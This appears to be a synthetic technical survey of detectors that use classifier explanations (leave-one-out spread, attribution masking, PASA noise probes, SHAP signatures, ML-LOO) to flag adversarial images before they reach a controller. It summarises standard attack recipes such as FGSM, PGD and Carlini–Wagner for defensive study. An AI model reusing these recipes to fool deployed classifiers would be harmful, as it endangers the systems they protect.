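# Using explanations of a classifier to detect and discard adversarial inputs before they reach a controller

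## Adversarial inputs, explanations and the detect-then-discard arrangement

A classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that sorts inputs such as photographs or records of network traffic into a fixed set of classes. An adversarial input is one that has been deliberately altered, usually by a small amount, to make the classifier get it wrong. The alteration often also changes the classifier's explanation, meaning the scores that show how much each part of the input contributed to the decision. A second program, the detector, can check for that change and hold back a suspicious input before anything acts on it. Researchers have built such detectors for image classifiers since the late 2010s, and more recently for systems that monitor computer networks for intrusions.

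The idea is most appealing when a classifier's output directly controls a machine. Mislabelling a holiday photo does little harm, but a car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign may not stop.

### How an attacker fools a classifier

Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, state the attacker's task in two conditions. Given a classifier $F$ and a clean input $x$, the attacker wants an altered input $x^*$ with

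$$F(x^*) \neq F(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \|x^* - x\| < \epsilon.$$

$\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change, so the budget is meaningful only when the norm is specified. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three usual norms. $L_0$ counts the features that changed, $L_2$ is straight-line distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single feature. If 1,000 pixels each shift by 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the change measures 1,000 in $L_0$, about 0.32 in $L_2$ and 0.01 in $L_\infty$.

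What makes these changes effective is their direction. Random noise mostly cancels itself out, and classifiers shrug off quite a lot of it, whereas an attacker pushes every feature the way that hurts most. Four recipes for doing so turn up again and again in tests of detectors:

- **FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes a single step, $x^* = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$, where $L$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the classifier is. Every feature moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss.
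- **BIM**, the basic iterative method, repeats that step many times at a smaller size and trims the result back inside the budget after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced it.
- **PGD**, projected gradient descent, works like BIM but starts from a random point inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and kept arriving at similar losses. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.
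- **Carlini–Wagner** turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that produces the wrong label. It minimises $\|\delta\| + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the change, $c$ is a weight, and $f$ drops to zero or below only once the attack has worked. A confidence setting makes the search carry on until the wrong class wins by a chosen margin.

All four use the classifier's gradients, so the attacker needs a copy of the model or a decent stand-in. A stand-in is often enough, because an input that fools one network frequently fools another.

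### An explanation worked out on four pixels

An attribution is a list of scores, one per input feature, saying how much each feature contributed to the model's output. The simplest way to get one is leave-one-out. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, define the score of feature $i$ as

$$\phi_i = f(x)_c - f(x_{(i)})_c,$$

where $c$ is the class the model chose, $f(x)_c$ is the probability it gave that class, and $x_{(i)}$ is the input with feature $i$ set to a reference value such as 0. A large positive score means that the decision leaned on that feature.

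A hypothetical classifier reads the brightness of four pixels and decides whether there is an obstacle ahead. It computes a linear score, $z = 10x_1 - 10x_2 + 10x_3 - 10x_4$, and converts it into a probability of "obstacle" with the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The clean input (0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1) gives $z = 3$, or a probability of 0.95. Blacking out the first pixel lowers $z$ to 1 and the probability to 0.73, so that pixel's leave-one-out score is 0.95 − 0.73 = 0.22. The scores for the other three pixels are computed the same way.

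Suppose an attacker uses FGSM with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1. The attack lowers pixels 1 and 3 by 0.1 and raises pixels 2 and 4 by 0.1. Each change lowers the score $z$ by 1, so $z$ drops from 3 to −1, and the classifier outputs "clear" with probability 0.73.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
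| Leave-one-out scores for "obstacle" | 0.22 | −0.03 | 0.45 | −0.03 | 0.20 |
| Adversarial input | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | |
| Leave-one-out scores for "clear" | −0.15 | 0.46 | −0.22 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

The scores have changed completely, but most of that change doesn't help a detector. Leave-one-out always explains the predicted class, so the pattern changes when the predicted class does. The detector also has no clean original for comparison, so it has to find something odd in the last row alone.

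The spread of the leave-one-out scores is a candidate for detecting forged inputs. An honest "clear" input such as (0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3) has $z = -3$, and its scores have a spread of 0.20, the same as the clean "obstacle". The forged input is closer to the boundary between the classes, where removing one pixel can change the classification, so its scores are more extreme. Yang and colleagues saw this in real networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where most images altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack had more widely spread scores than a typical natural image.

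The same example shows how the signal can fail. With a budget of 0.15, the attacker can push $z$ to −3, and the spread falls to 0.18, lower than for the clean inputs. Conversely, a clean input near the boundary would look adversarial.

(Four pixels make the attack look cruder than it is, since a change of 0.1 would be visible. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the shift in a linear score can reach $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ the number of features. With 10,000 features and an average weight of 0.04, a budget of 0.01 is enough to move the score by the same four points.)

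### Integrated gradients, Shapley values and activation maps

Leave-one-out removes features one at a time and ignores how they act together. Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, instead moves the whole input gradually from a neutral baseline $x'$, often a black image, to the real input $x$, and adds up the gradient of the output $F$ along the way:

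$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The scores then add up exactly to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the output on the input and the output on the baseline. For the clean four-pixel input and a black baseline, the scores are 0.30, −0.15, 0.45 and −0.15. They sum to 0.45, the difference between the output of 0.95 on the input and 0.50 on the black image. The leave-one-out scores for the same input sum to 0.62, which does not correspond to any particular quantity.

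Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Write $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, with the rest replaced or averaged out. With $d$ features in a set $N$, feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

In words, this is the average change in the output when feature $i$ is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one by one. Computing the sum exactly takes $2^d$ evaluations, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. In practice people use SHAP, a family of approximations introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

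*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced the class activation map, which is coarser. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small grids, each showing where in the picture some pattern appeared. The network averages each grid, then adds up the averages, using a set of weights for each class, to get that class's score. Adding up the grids themselves with the same weights gives a heat map of the regions that contributed to the score.

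These methods can give different results for the same input without any of them being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the first feature, while the Shapley value splits it equally between the two. The attribution method and its baseline are therefore part of a detector's design, and an alarm level tuned on one set of scores can't simply be reused for another.

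### From sensor to controller

In the detect-then-discard arrangement, an input passes through these steps:

1. A sensor delivers the input, perhaps a camera frame or a record of a network connection. The attacker may tamper with the data or with the scene itself. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed them with a phone, and found that a large fraction still fooled the classifier.
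2. The classifier assigns a class.
3. An attribution method scores the features behind that choice. This takes extra computation: one more run of the model per feature for leave-one-out, and somewhere between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations for integrated gradients.
4. The detector turns the attribution, sometimes along with other signals, into a measure of suspicion and decides whether to flag the input.
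5. If there is no flag, the classifier's output goes on to the controller, the component that turns it into an action such as steering a drone or blocking traffic. If there is a flag, the system discards the input and alerts the user, and the controller does whatever its designers chose as a fallback.

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) follows this pattern up to the point of flagging adversarial inputs. Its classifier looks for intrusions in the traffic of internet-connected devices, and the adversarial-input detector learns from SHAP attributions of clean and adversarial records.

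Why not just build a classifier that resists attack? The standard method, adversarial training, generates attacks during training and teaches the network the right answers to them. Mądry and colleagues express it as a contest in which the attacker picks the worst change within the budget and the trainer picks the model parameters $\theta$ that keep the resulting loss low:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

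Here $y$ is the correct label and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of allowed changes. Their best CIFAR-10 network classified only 46% of images correctly under the strongest attack they tried. Later methods have improved on that 2017 figure, but adversarial training still means retraining the model, takes much more computation and usually lowers accuracy somewhat on clean inputs. A detector doesn't change the classifier, so an operator can add one to a system already in service. Some detectors, including the one Bhusal and colleagues propose, set their thresholds from clean inputs and need no examples of attacks.

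At best, a detector removes a wrong classification without supplying the correct one, which helps only if the controller can manage for a while without that input. Detection is also not obviously easier than classifying adversarial inputs correctly, and Bhusal and colleagues themselves call the two equally challenging.

### Two other uses of explanations

This arrangement differs from explaining a detector's decision to a person, though the two are easily confused. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is an example of the latter. Its detector does not use the classifier it protects. It computes 51 numbers from the image: 9 describe its frequencies, 39 its brightness gradients, 2 its edges and texture, and 1 its distance from a reference set of normal images. A small model then uses these numbers to classify the image as adversarial or normal. With decision trees as the small model,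 and the same kind of attack in training and testing, accuracy ranged from 99.50% to 99.85%. SHAP is applied only after detection, to show which of the 51 numbers drove the decision. That may well help an auditor, but the explanation describes the detector and plays no part in the detection.

The other related approach is to have a person judge the heat map by eye. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest showing a doctor which part of a scan led a network to its prediction, so that the doctor can allow for the model's weaknesses. Bhusal and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both print pairs of maps, clean and attacked, that plainly differ, but an operator trying to spot attacks in the field would see only one map, with no clean version for comparison. Heat maps can also look convincing without reflecting what the network has learned. Sarpong and Commey recount an experiment with guided backpropagation,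 one way of drawing such maps, in which the maps stayed much the same after the experimenters replaced the network's weights with random numbers. Steering many times a second also leaves no time for a person to check each map.

### Measuring a detector

The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Both depend on the threshold the operator sets for flagging an input, and lowering it raises both. The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

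The four-pixel classifier illustrates all three. Its two clean inputs had spreads of 0.20, and its two forgeries had spreads of 0.32 and 0.18. An alarm at 0.25 catches one of the two forgeries and flags neither clean input, so the true positive rate is 50% and the false positive rate is zero. The forgery has the wider spread in two of the four possible pairs of a forgery and a clean input, so the AUC is 0.5, the same as random guessing, even though the alarm at 0.25 catches half the forgeries without a false alarm.

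When Yang and colleagues trained a FeatureLens detector with a small neural network on Carlini–Wagner attacks and tested it on DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial photographs, the AUC was 0.992 but the accuracy was only 86%. The detector ranked the images almost perfectly, but its cut-off was in the wrong place for an attack that was not in its training data. All of these figures also depend on whether the attack is designed to fool only the classifier or, as in an adaptive attack, the detector as well.

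## Flagging inputs by a statistic of the explanation

The simplest detectors reduce an attribution to one or two numbers and flag the input when a number crosses a threshold. They need no second trained model, and an operator can check the number behind a flag that looks wrong. Some measure the attribution directly, while others black out features or add noise to the input and measure what changes.

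### The spread of leave-one-out scores

In its basic form, the detector of Yang and colleagues computes leave-one-out scores for the predicted class and takes their interquartile range,

$$\mathrm{IQR}(\phi) = Q(0.75) - Q(0.25),$$

where $Q(p)$ is the smallest value that at least a share $p$ of the scores do not exceed. This is the width of the middle half of the scores, so a few extreme pixels can't affect it. The detector flags an input whose range is too wide.

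The four-pixel classifier from the previous section gives a small example. With only four scores, the 25th percentile is the lowest score and the 75th is the third lowest. For the clean "obstacle" image the sorted scores are −0.03, −0.03, 0.22 and 0.45, so the range is 0.22 − (−0.03) = 0.25. For the image that FGSM altered with a budget of 0.1, they are −0.22, −0.15, 0.46 and 0.46, and the range is 0.68. Larger budgets push the image further into the wrong class:

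| Input | Score $z$ | Probability of predicted class | Standard deviation | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean "obstacle" | 3 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Attacked, budget 0.10 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Attacked, budget 0.15 | −3 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Attacked, budget 0.20 | −5 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The interquartile range detects the 0.15 attack, which the standard deviation missed, though with only four scores this is partly luck. At 0.20 both statistics fall below their clean values, because the image is so far inside the wrong class that no single pixel has much effect on the classification.

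Yang and colleagues conjecture that attacks tend to push inputs into unstable regions, such as the area near the boundary where the 0.10 attack lands. They cite earlier work in which the explanations of adversarially trained networks changed less, which suggests that the instability comes from the classifier, not the attribution method. If so, an operator who has adversarially trained a classifier should probably expect a weaker signal from its explanations.

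They also acknowledge that the interquartile range works for adversarial inputs near the boundary but does badly when the attacker varies the confidence of the wrong answer, as the last row of the table shows. To address this, they also measure the spread for neurons inside the network and train a small model to combine the results.

The choice of statistic seems to matter less. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, a common type of deep image network, the interquartile range, the standard deviation and the median absolute deviation (the typical distance of a score from the median score) all did well. The interquartile range had the highest AUC against each of the three attacks, which were Carlini–Wagner, PGD and JSMA, which tries to change as few pixels as possible.

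### Masking the highest-scoring features

In *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019) use attribution scores to decide which features to remove. They hypothesize that an attack which barely changes the image must work through a small number of features with very high scores. Blacking out those features should then undo the wrong label, while a correct label should stay the same because many other features support it.

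The procedure first computes integrated gradients against a black baseline. It ranks the features with positive scores, sets the top few to black and runs the classifier again. If the label stays the same, it masks a slightly larger share of them and repeats the test. The share at which the label changes measures how robust the decision is, and a detector flags inputs whose label changes when only a small share is masked.

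Jha and colleagues argue that one check at the largest allowed mask is enough, because masking more positive features can only move the output further in the same direction. This isn't always true of deep networks. The label can change when either of two features is masked alone and change back when both are masked, so it is safer to mask features step by step and check the label at each step.

| Images | Share masked | Clean images that change label | Attacked images that change label |
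|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | top 20% | 19% | 53% (Carlini–Wagner) to 72% (FGSM) |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | top 0.4% | 33% | 71% (PGD) to 97% (Carlini–Wagner) |

The test flags an input if masking changes its label, so the third column is a false positive rate. On ImageNet, the test would discard a third of clean photographs when it masks 0.4% of the pixels, about 200 in a 224-by-224 image, and 18% when it masks 0.1%. A controller could not work with false positive rates this high unless it had another way to confirm the flags.

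The method does much better at catching patches, printed designs that an attacker can place in a scene to force a chosen label. Jha and colleagues pasted a banana patch covering a quarter of the picture onto 1,000 ImageNet photographs and fooled the classifier on 347. Masking the top 0.4% of pixels changed the label on 99.71% of those. The rate was 98.14% for a toaster patch and 99.20% for a smaller baseball patch. Most of the masked pixels lay on the patch. The method still flags some clean photographs, but detecting patches matters for a system that uses a camera.

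The concentration hypothesis, that attacks act through a few powerful features, is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' results. The interquartile range ignores the top quarter of the scores, so it would not change if an attack acted only through the top 0.4%. Bhusal and colleagues also report that positive scores cover more pixels in their attacked ImageNet photographs than in clean ones. The hypothesis looks well supported for patches. For attacks that change every pixel a little, a simpler explanation of the changed labels is that many of these images sit just over the decision boundary, where removing almost any supporting pixels would move them back across it.

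### PASA: adding noise and measuring two changes

Earlier detectors had already used noise as a probe, on the theory that the classifier's output reacts differently to it on clean and attacked images. One of them needed more than 2,000 noisy copies of every image. PASA, the detector by Bhusal and colleagues, makes do with one copy, and measures how the attribution reacts as well as the output. For an input $x$ it works as follows:

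1. Add Gaussian noise to get a copy $\tilde{x}$. The standard deviation of the noise is a chosen fraction, called the spread, of the gap between the largest and smallest values in $x$.
2. Run the classifier on both versions and record the logits $Z$, the raw class scores before the network converts them into probabilities. The logit change is $\delta_1 = \|Z(\tilde{x}) - Z(x)\|_1$, the sum of the absolute differences.
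3. Compute integrated gradients for both versions. The attribution change is $\delta_2 = \|\mathrm{IG}(\tilde{x}) - \mathrm{IG}(x)\|_1$.
4. Compare each change with its own threshold.

Bhusal and colleagues measured both changes on 5,000 clean training images and chose thresholds that gave false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on held-out clean images. The spread of the noise is 0.15 for CIFAR-10, or about 38 of the 255 brightness levels on an image that uses the full range. That is nearly five times the smallest attack budget they tested. For MNIST the spread is 0.005, or roughly one level.

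### How closely the two changes are linked

Bhusal and colleagues give a derivation for why noise that moves the output should also move the attribution. It covers a network with a single layer, $F(x) = H(\langle w, x\rangle)$, where $w$ is a list of weights, $\langle w, x\rangle$ is the weighted sum of the features and $H$ is a smooth function such as the logistic. Everywhere on the path from the baseline $x'$ to the input, the gradient for feature $i$ is $w_i$ times a factor that all features share. Integrated gradients therefore divides the total change in output in proportion to each feature's part of the weighted sum:

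$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \big[F(x) - F(x')\big]\,\frac{(x_i - x'_i)\,w_i}{\langle x - x', w\rangle}.$$

The four-pixel classifier is a network of this kind. Its output is 0.45 higher for the clean image than for the black baseline. The pixels contribute 2, −1, 3 and −1 to a weighted sum of 3, so the formula gives scores of 0.30, −0.15, 0.45 and −0.15, the same as in the previous section.

For the noise $\eta = \tilde{x} - x$, Bhusal and colleagues then treat the change in attribution as if it were the attribution of the noisy copy with the original as its baseline. That gives

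$$\delta_2 \approx \big|F(\tilde{x}) - F(x)\big| \cdot \frac{\|\eta \odot w\|_1}{|\langle \eta, w\rangle|},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. From this they conclude that the attribution change is proportional to the change in output.

The proportionality is loose even for one layer, because the fraction on the right depends on the particular noise. Suppose the noise adds 0.02 to pixels 1 and 2 of the clean image. The effects of these two changes on $z$ cancel, so $z$ stays at 3 and the output doesn't change. The attribution of pixel 1 still goes from 0.302 to 0.332 and that of pixel 2 from −0.151 to −0.181, a total absolute change of 0.06.

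The derivation shows much less for a deep network, because the network's gradients generally change direction along the path. There is then no single list of weights $w$ to put in the formula, and so no closed form. The derivation still gives a reason to expect the two changes to be related. If they were strictly linked, PASA would gain nothing from the attribution change that it couldn't get from the logit change, which takes less computation.

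### What each signal contributes

Bhusal and colleagues tested this directly by running the detector with each signal alone. These are the AUCs at a budget of 32/255, with the name of the network in brackets where they used more than one:

| Data | Attack | Logit change only | Attribution change only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| MNIST | PGD | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
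| CIFAR-10 (ResNet) | FGSM | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet) | PGD | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 (VGG) | FGSM | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 (VGG) | PGD | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet (MobileNet) | FGSM | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| ImageNet (MobileNet) | PGD | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet (ResNet) | FGSM | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet (ResNet) | PGD | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.98 |

So the attribution does improve detection, at least on some networks. Without it, PASA would miss PGD attacks on the CIFAR-10 ResNet. On VGG, an older and simpler type of network, it adds almost nothing at this budget, and on MNIST all of the detection comes from the logits. Bhusal and colleagues say the attribution signal is weaker on MNIST because its images are small and have fewer features to score.

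A signal with an AUC far below 0.5 can still be useful. An AUC of 0.22 means that attacked images usually look less suspicious than clean ones, and reversing the comparison would give 0.78. On the same CIFAR-10 network, the logit change usually ranks FGSM images as more suspicious than clean ones, but PGD images as less suspicious.

### The direction of the effect

Bhusal and colleagues discuss a similar reversal between datasets. On MNIST, noise changes the logits and attributions less for clean images than for attacked ones. On CIFAR-10, it changes them more for clean images, and least for images from the strongest attacks. The results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are similar to those on CIFAR-10.

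Their explanation is that clean photographs lie close to class boundaries, so noise easily changes the output, while attacked photographs lie far outside the region that the training data covers, where a bit more noise makes little difference. Attacked digits, they say, stay among the clean ones. The evidence is a two-dimensional projection of the networks' internal features for 10,000 clean images and their FGSM versions. Such projections can distort distances badly, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

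This is nearly the opposite of Yang and colleagues' conjecture that attacks lead into unstable regions. Both can be right about different attacks, since a low-confidence Carlini–Wagner attack stops soon after it crosses the boundary, whereas PGD with a large budget keeps going. In the four-pixel classifier, a small change in $z$ moves the output probability about four times as much for the 0.10 attack as for the clean image, and about one-seventh as much for the 0.20 attack. This is only an analogy, because PASA uses logits, which don't flatten out in the same way. Distance from the boundary can't fully explain the difference, because on MNIST the direction stays the same for FGSM and PGD even at the largest budget.

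A developer can measure how large the changes usually are from clean images, but needs examples of attacks to learn whether attacks make them larger or smaller. Without those examples, an operator could flag both unusually large and unusually small changes, but would have to split the permitted false positives between them.

### Tuning the noise, and two versions of the rule

PASA also needs adversarial inputs to choose its noise level. Bhusal and colleagues describe the method as unsupervised and attack-agnostic, and they do set its thresholds from clean images. But they choose the noise level by scoring a series of values on a validation set of clean and adversarial inputs and keeping the best. For MNIST, they show this search against several attacks, and a noise level of 0.005 gives the best AUC.

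Tuning one number per dataset, the noise level, relies on attacks much less than training a classifier on thousands of attacked images does. But the published results still describe a detector tuned with knowledge of attacks, and an attack that calls for a different noise level could do better against it. Anyone repeating the work will also find that the search as described can't produce the reported values of 0.15 and 0.35, since it starts at 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and rises in steps of 0.1.

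The decision rule has a more serious ambiguity. Bhusal and colleagues describe the design as rejecting an input if either change fails its threshold, but they describe the evaluation as rejecting it only if both fail. With each threshold set to a 5% false positive rate, the first rule would flag 9.75% of clean images and the second 0.25% if the two changes were independent on clean images. The real changes are correlated, so the gap should be narrower, but an operator still has to choose one rule and measure its combined false positive rate.

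For PGD on the ImageNet ResNet, signals with AUCs of 0.83 and 0.13 combine to give an AUC of 0.98, and neither version makes it easy to see how. A signal with an AUC below 0.5 would normally lower the combined AUC.

The more recent *USAD* (2026) also uses a noise probe but computes no explanation. It compares clean and adversarial inputs by the spread of their internal features and by how those features vary together under Gaussian noise. Unlike PASA, it has a proof that the false-alarm rate stays under control. The case for computing attributions therefore rests on results like those for PGD on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, where the logits alone were misleading.

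### Choosing an attribution method

*SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by several of the PASA researchers, compared eight attribution methods on three security tasks: spotting anomalies in system logs, classifying malicious PDF files and detecting adversarial images. It scored each method on several measures, of which faithfulness and max-sensitivity matter most here. Faithfulness is how well a feature's score matches the drop in probability when that feature changes. Max-sensitivity is how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and *SoK* counts a low value as good.

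| Method | How it scores a feature | Faithfulness | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Slope of the output at the input | 0.105 | 0.726 |
| Gradient × input | That slope times the feature's value | 0.668 | 0.315 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up from a baseline | 0.777 | 0.183 |
| DeepLIFT | Neuron activity compared with a reference | 0.667 | 0.242 |
| GradientSHAP | Gradients averaged over random baselines | 0.746 | 0.262 |
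| LIME | Linear model fitted to altered copies | 0.217 | 0.249 |
| SHAP | Approximate Shapley values | 0.171 | 0.390 |
| Occlusion | Drop in output when a baseline replaces the feature | 0.676 | 0.408 |

Integrated gradients scores best on both, but these scores measure the quality of explanations, not how useful they are for detecting attacks. A detector that uses a single attribution works only if that attribution changes when an attacker alters the input, and max-sensitivity penalises such changes. Bhusal and colleagues show results on adversarial images for only two of the methods. On CIFAR-10, the median absolute deviation of the attribution scores separated clean images from PGD attacks with plain gradient, which has the lowest faithfulness of the eight methods, but not with integrated gradients.

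The direction of the effect was unreliable here too. Their rule flagged MNIST images whose median absolute deviation was above 0.011, but CIFAR-10 images whose deviation was below 0.75. The CIFAR-10 rule caught 93.5% of the adversarial images, and 99.6% of the images it flagged were adversarial. They say the approach doesn't suit ImageNet and can't handle attacks of mixed confidence.

Yang and colleagues found leave-one-out the best attribution method for detection, ahead of integrated gradients. However, the 2023 review gave its lowest overall rating to occlusion, which is essentially the same technique. The PASA experiments don't resolve this disagreement, because the baseline they call U-LOO applies Yang and colleagues' interquartile range to integrated gradients instead of leave-one-out. Its average AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.51 with VGG and 0.61 with ResNet. These results count only against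 that combination, and they conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that it was competitive on a CIFAR-10 ResNet.

On this evidence, leave-one-out is the better-supported choice for a statistic of spread, but plain gradient takes little compute and is worth trying as an alternative. Integrated gradients has performed best as part of a noise probe, and Bhusal and colleagues consider it harder to forge than plain gradient. Anyone building a detector should rerun the comparison on the classifier they mean to protect.

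### Cost

With one run of the classifier per feature, leave-one-out is the most expensive of the three:

| Detector | Extra work per input |
|---|---|
| Interquartile range of leave-one-out scores | 3,072 runs for a CIFAR-10 image, 150,528 for a 224-by-224 colour image |
| Masking | 20 to 300 gradient evaluations, plus one run per masking step |
| PASA | One run on the noisy copy, plus 40 to 600 gradient evaluations |

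(Removing whole pixels instead of single colour values would cut the leave-one-out figures to a third, and a graphics processor can do many of the runs in parallel.)

In timing tests on an NVIDIA TITAN Xp graphics card, PASA took 15.6 milliseconds per image and U-LOO took 54. This is odd, because U-LOO as described computes one attribution and PASA computes two. Detectors that use no attributions took between 0.7 and 8.5 milliseconds. A camera running at 30 frames a second allows 33 milliseconds per frame, so PASA would be fast enough on that hardware. But Bhusal and colleagues don't give the image size or the number of integration steps used in these tests, and either could change the times severalfold.

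## Training a second model to recognise abnormal explanations

A threshold on a single number works only if attacks push that number in a known direction, but the direction differs between datasets and attacks. A second model can learn a more complicated pattern from examples. Some researchers train it on the explanations of both clean and adversarial inputs, while others train it on clean explanations alone and flag any that look unfamiliar. Both approaches add a model that the operator must maintain and that an attacker may also be able to fool.

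### SHAP signatures of a late layer

In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) trained a detector on SHAP values for neurons instead of pixels. They chose the penultimate layer, the last before the class scores, because its neurons respond to high-level features of the image. In their CIFAR-10 classifier, a 56-layer ResNet, this layer has 64 neurons. Each neuron gets one SHAP value for each of the ten classes, and these 640 values form the image's signature. A small neural network classifies each signature as normal or adversarial.

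Because the signature covers all ten classes, it can show traces of the class the attacker tried to hide. In one example, an attack made the classifier label a car as a cat. Normal cars had five distinctive rows in their signatures. The altered car's signature kept two of those rows and also showed part of a pattern typical of cats. Fidel and colleagues suggest that the two remaining rows correspond to features that a small change can't remove, though they call this speculation.

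The CIFAR-10 detector was trained on 19,463 clean and 10,134 adversarial images, which covered a wide range of attacks, norms and settings. Its AUC was 0.966, and a similar detector for MNIST reached 0.967. Fidel and colleagues report high true positive rates for most attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, so a few attacks apparently got through more often. They then left each combination of attack and norm out of the training data in turn and tested on it. The AUC hardly changed, at 0.965 for CIFAR-10 and 0.973 for MNIST. Leaving out only one combination at a time made the test easier, because a detector tested on PGD under $L_2$ could still have been trained on PGD under $L_\infty$.

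It is less clear how much SHAP itself contributes. Only a weighted sum separates the penultimate layer from the raw class scores. Let $a_i$ be the activity of neuron $i$, $\bar{a}_i$ its average over a set of reference images, and $w_{ij}$ its weight for class $j$. If the average stands in for an absent neuron, the Shapley value for the class score is simply

$$\phi_{ij} = w_{ij}\,(a_i - \bar{a}_i).$$

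The weights are the same for every image, so the 64 activities determine all 640 values. Converting the scores into probabilities complicates the formula but adds no information. A detector that read the activities directly might do just as well, but Fidel and colleagues don't report that comparison.

### Measuring the spread inside the network

Yang and colleagues examined inner neurons to catch the high-confidence attacks that their interquartile range test misses. An image from such an attack has almost the same pixels as the original but very different class scores, so the network's responses to the two images must diverge gradually from layer to layer. Yang and colleagues therefore expected the middle layers to show some uncertainty even when the output shows none.

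Yang and colleagues' multi-layer detector, ML-LOO, computes leave-one-out scores for individual neurons, using the neuron's activity in place of the class probability. One run of the classifier gives the activity of every neuron, so ML-LOO needs no more runs than the single-layer version. The detector then computes the interquartile range of each neuron's scores and combines the ranges by logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. They fitted the weights on 1,000 adversarial images and 1,000 clean ones.

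ML-LOO did well on most networks against the kinds of attack it was trained on. It caught 98% of Carlini–Wagner images on a CIFAR-10 ResNet at a false positive rate of 5%. One of its worst results was on a CIFAR-100 DenseNet, where it caught 66% of Carlini–Wagner images at a false positive rate of 5% and only 7% at a rate of 1%, even though the AUC was 0.958.

To test mixed confidence, Yang and colleagues trained one version on Carlini–Wagner images with confidence settings between 1 and 29, and another on PGD images with budgets between 1/255 and 8/255. These are the results on the CIFAR-10 ResNet:

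| Attack in the test | AUC | True positive rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, confidence 0 | 0.711 | 21% |
| Carlini–Wagner, mixed confidence | 0.840 | 42% |
| Carlini–Wagner, confidence 50 | 0.988 | 94% |
| PGD, budget 0.005 | 0.767 | 23% |
| PGD, mixed budgets | 0.953 | 77% |
| PGD, budget 0.03 | 0.996 | 98% |

ML-LOO beat three rival detectors on the mixed Carlini–Wagner set, where the best of them had an AUC of 0.649. But the original weakness is now reversed, with high-confidence attacks the easiest to catch and most low-confidence ones getting through. One rival detector has identical scores on both sets, so the 98% result above seems to come from the same low-confidence images. If so, the drop from 98% to 21% comes entirely from the change in training data.

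Yang and colleagues also trained ML-LOO on Carlini–Wagner images alone and tested it on other attacks. Two of these are new here. DeepFool moves an image just past the nearest class boundary, and Boundary Attack looks for a similarly small change using only the classifier's decisions. The table gives true positive rates at a false positive rate of 5%:

| Attack in the test | Trained on the same attack | Trained on Carlini–Wagner only |
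|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 96% | 96% |
| Boundary Attack | 99% | 97% |
| JSMA | 82% | 91% |
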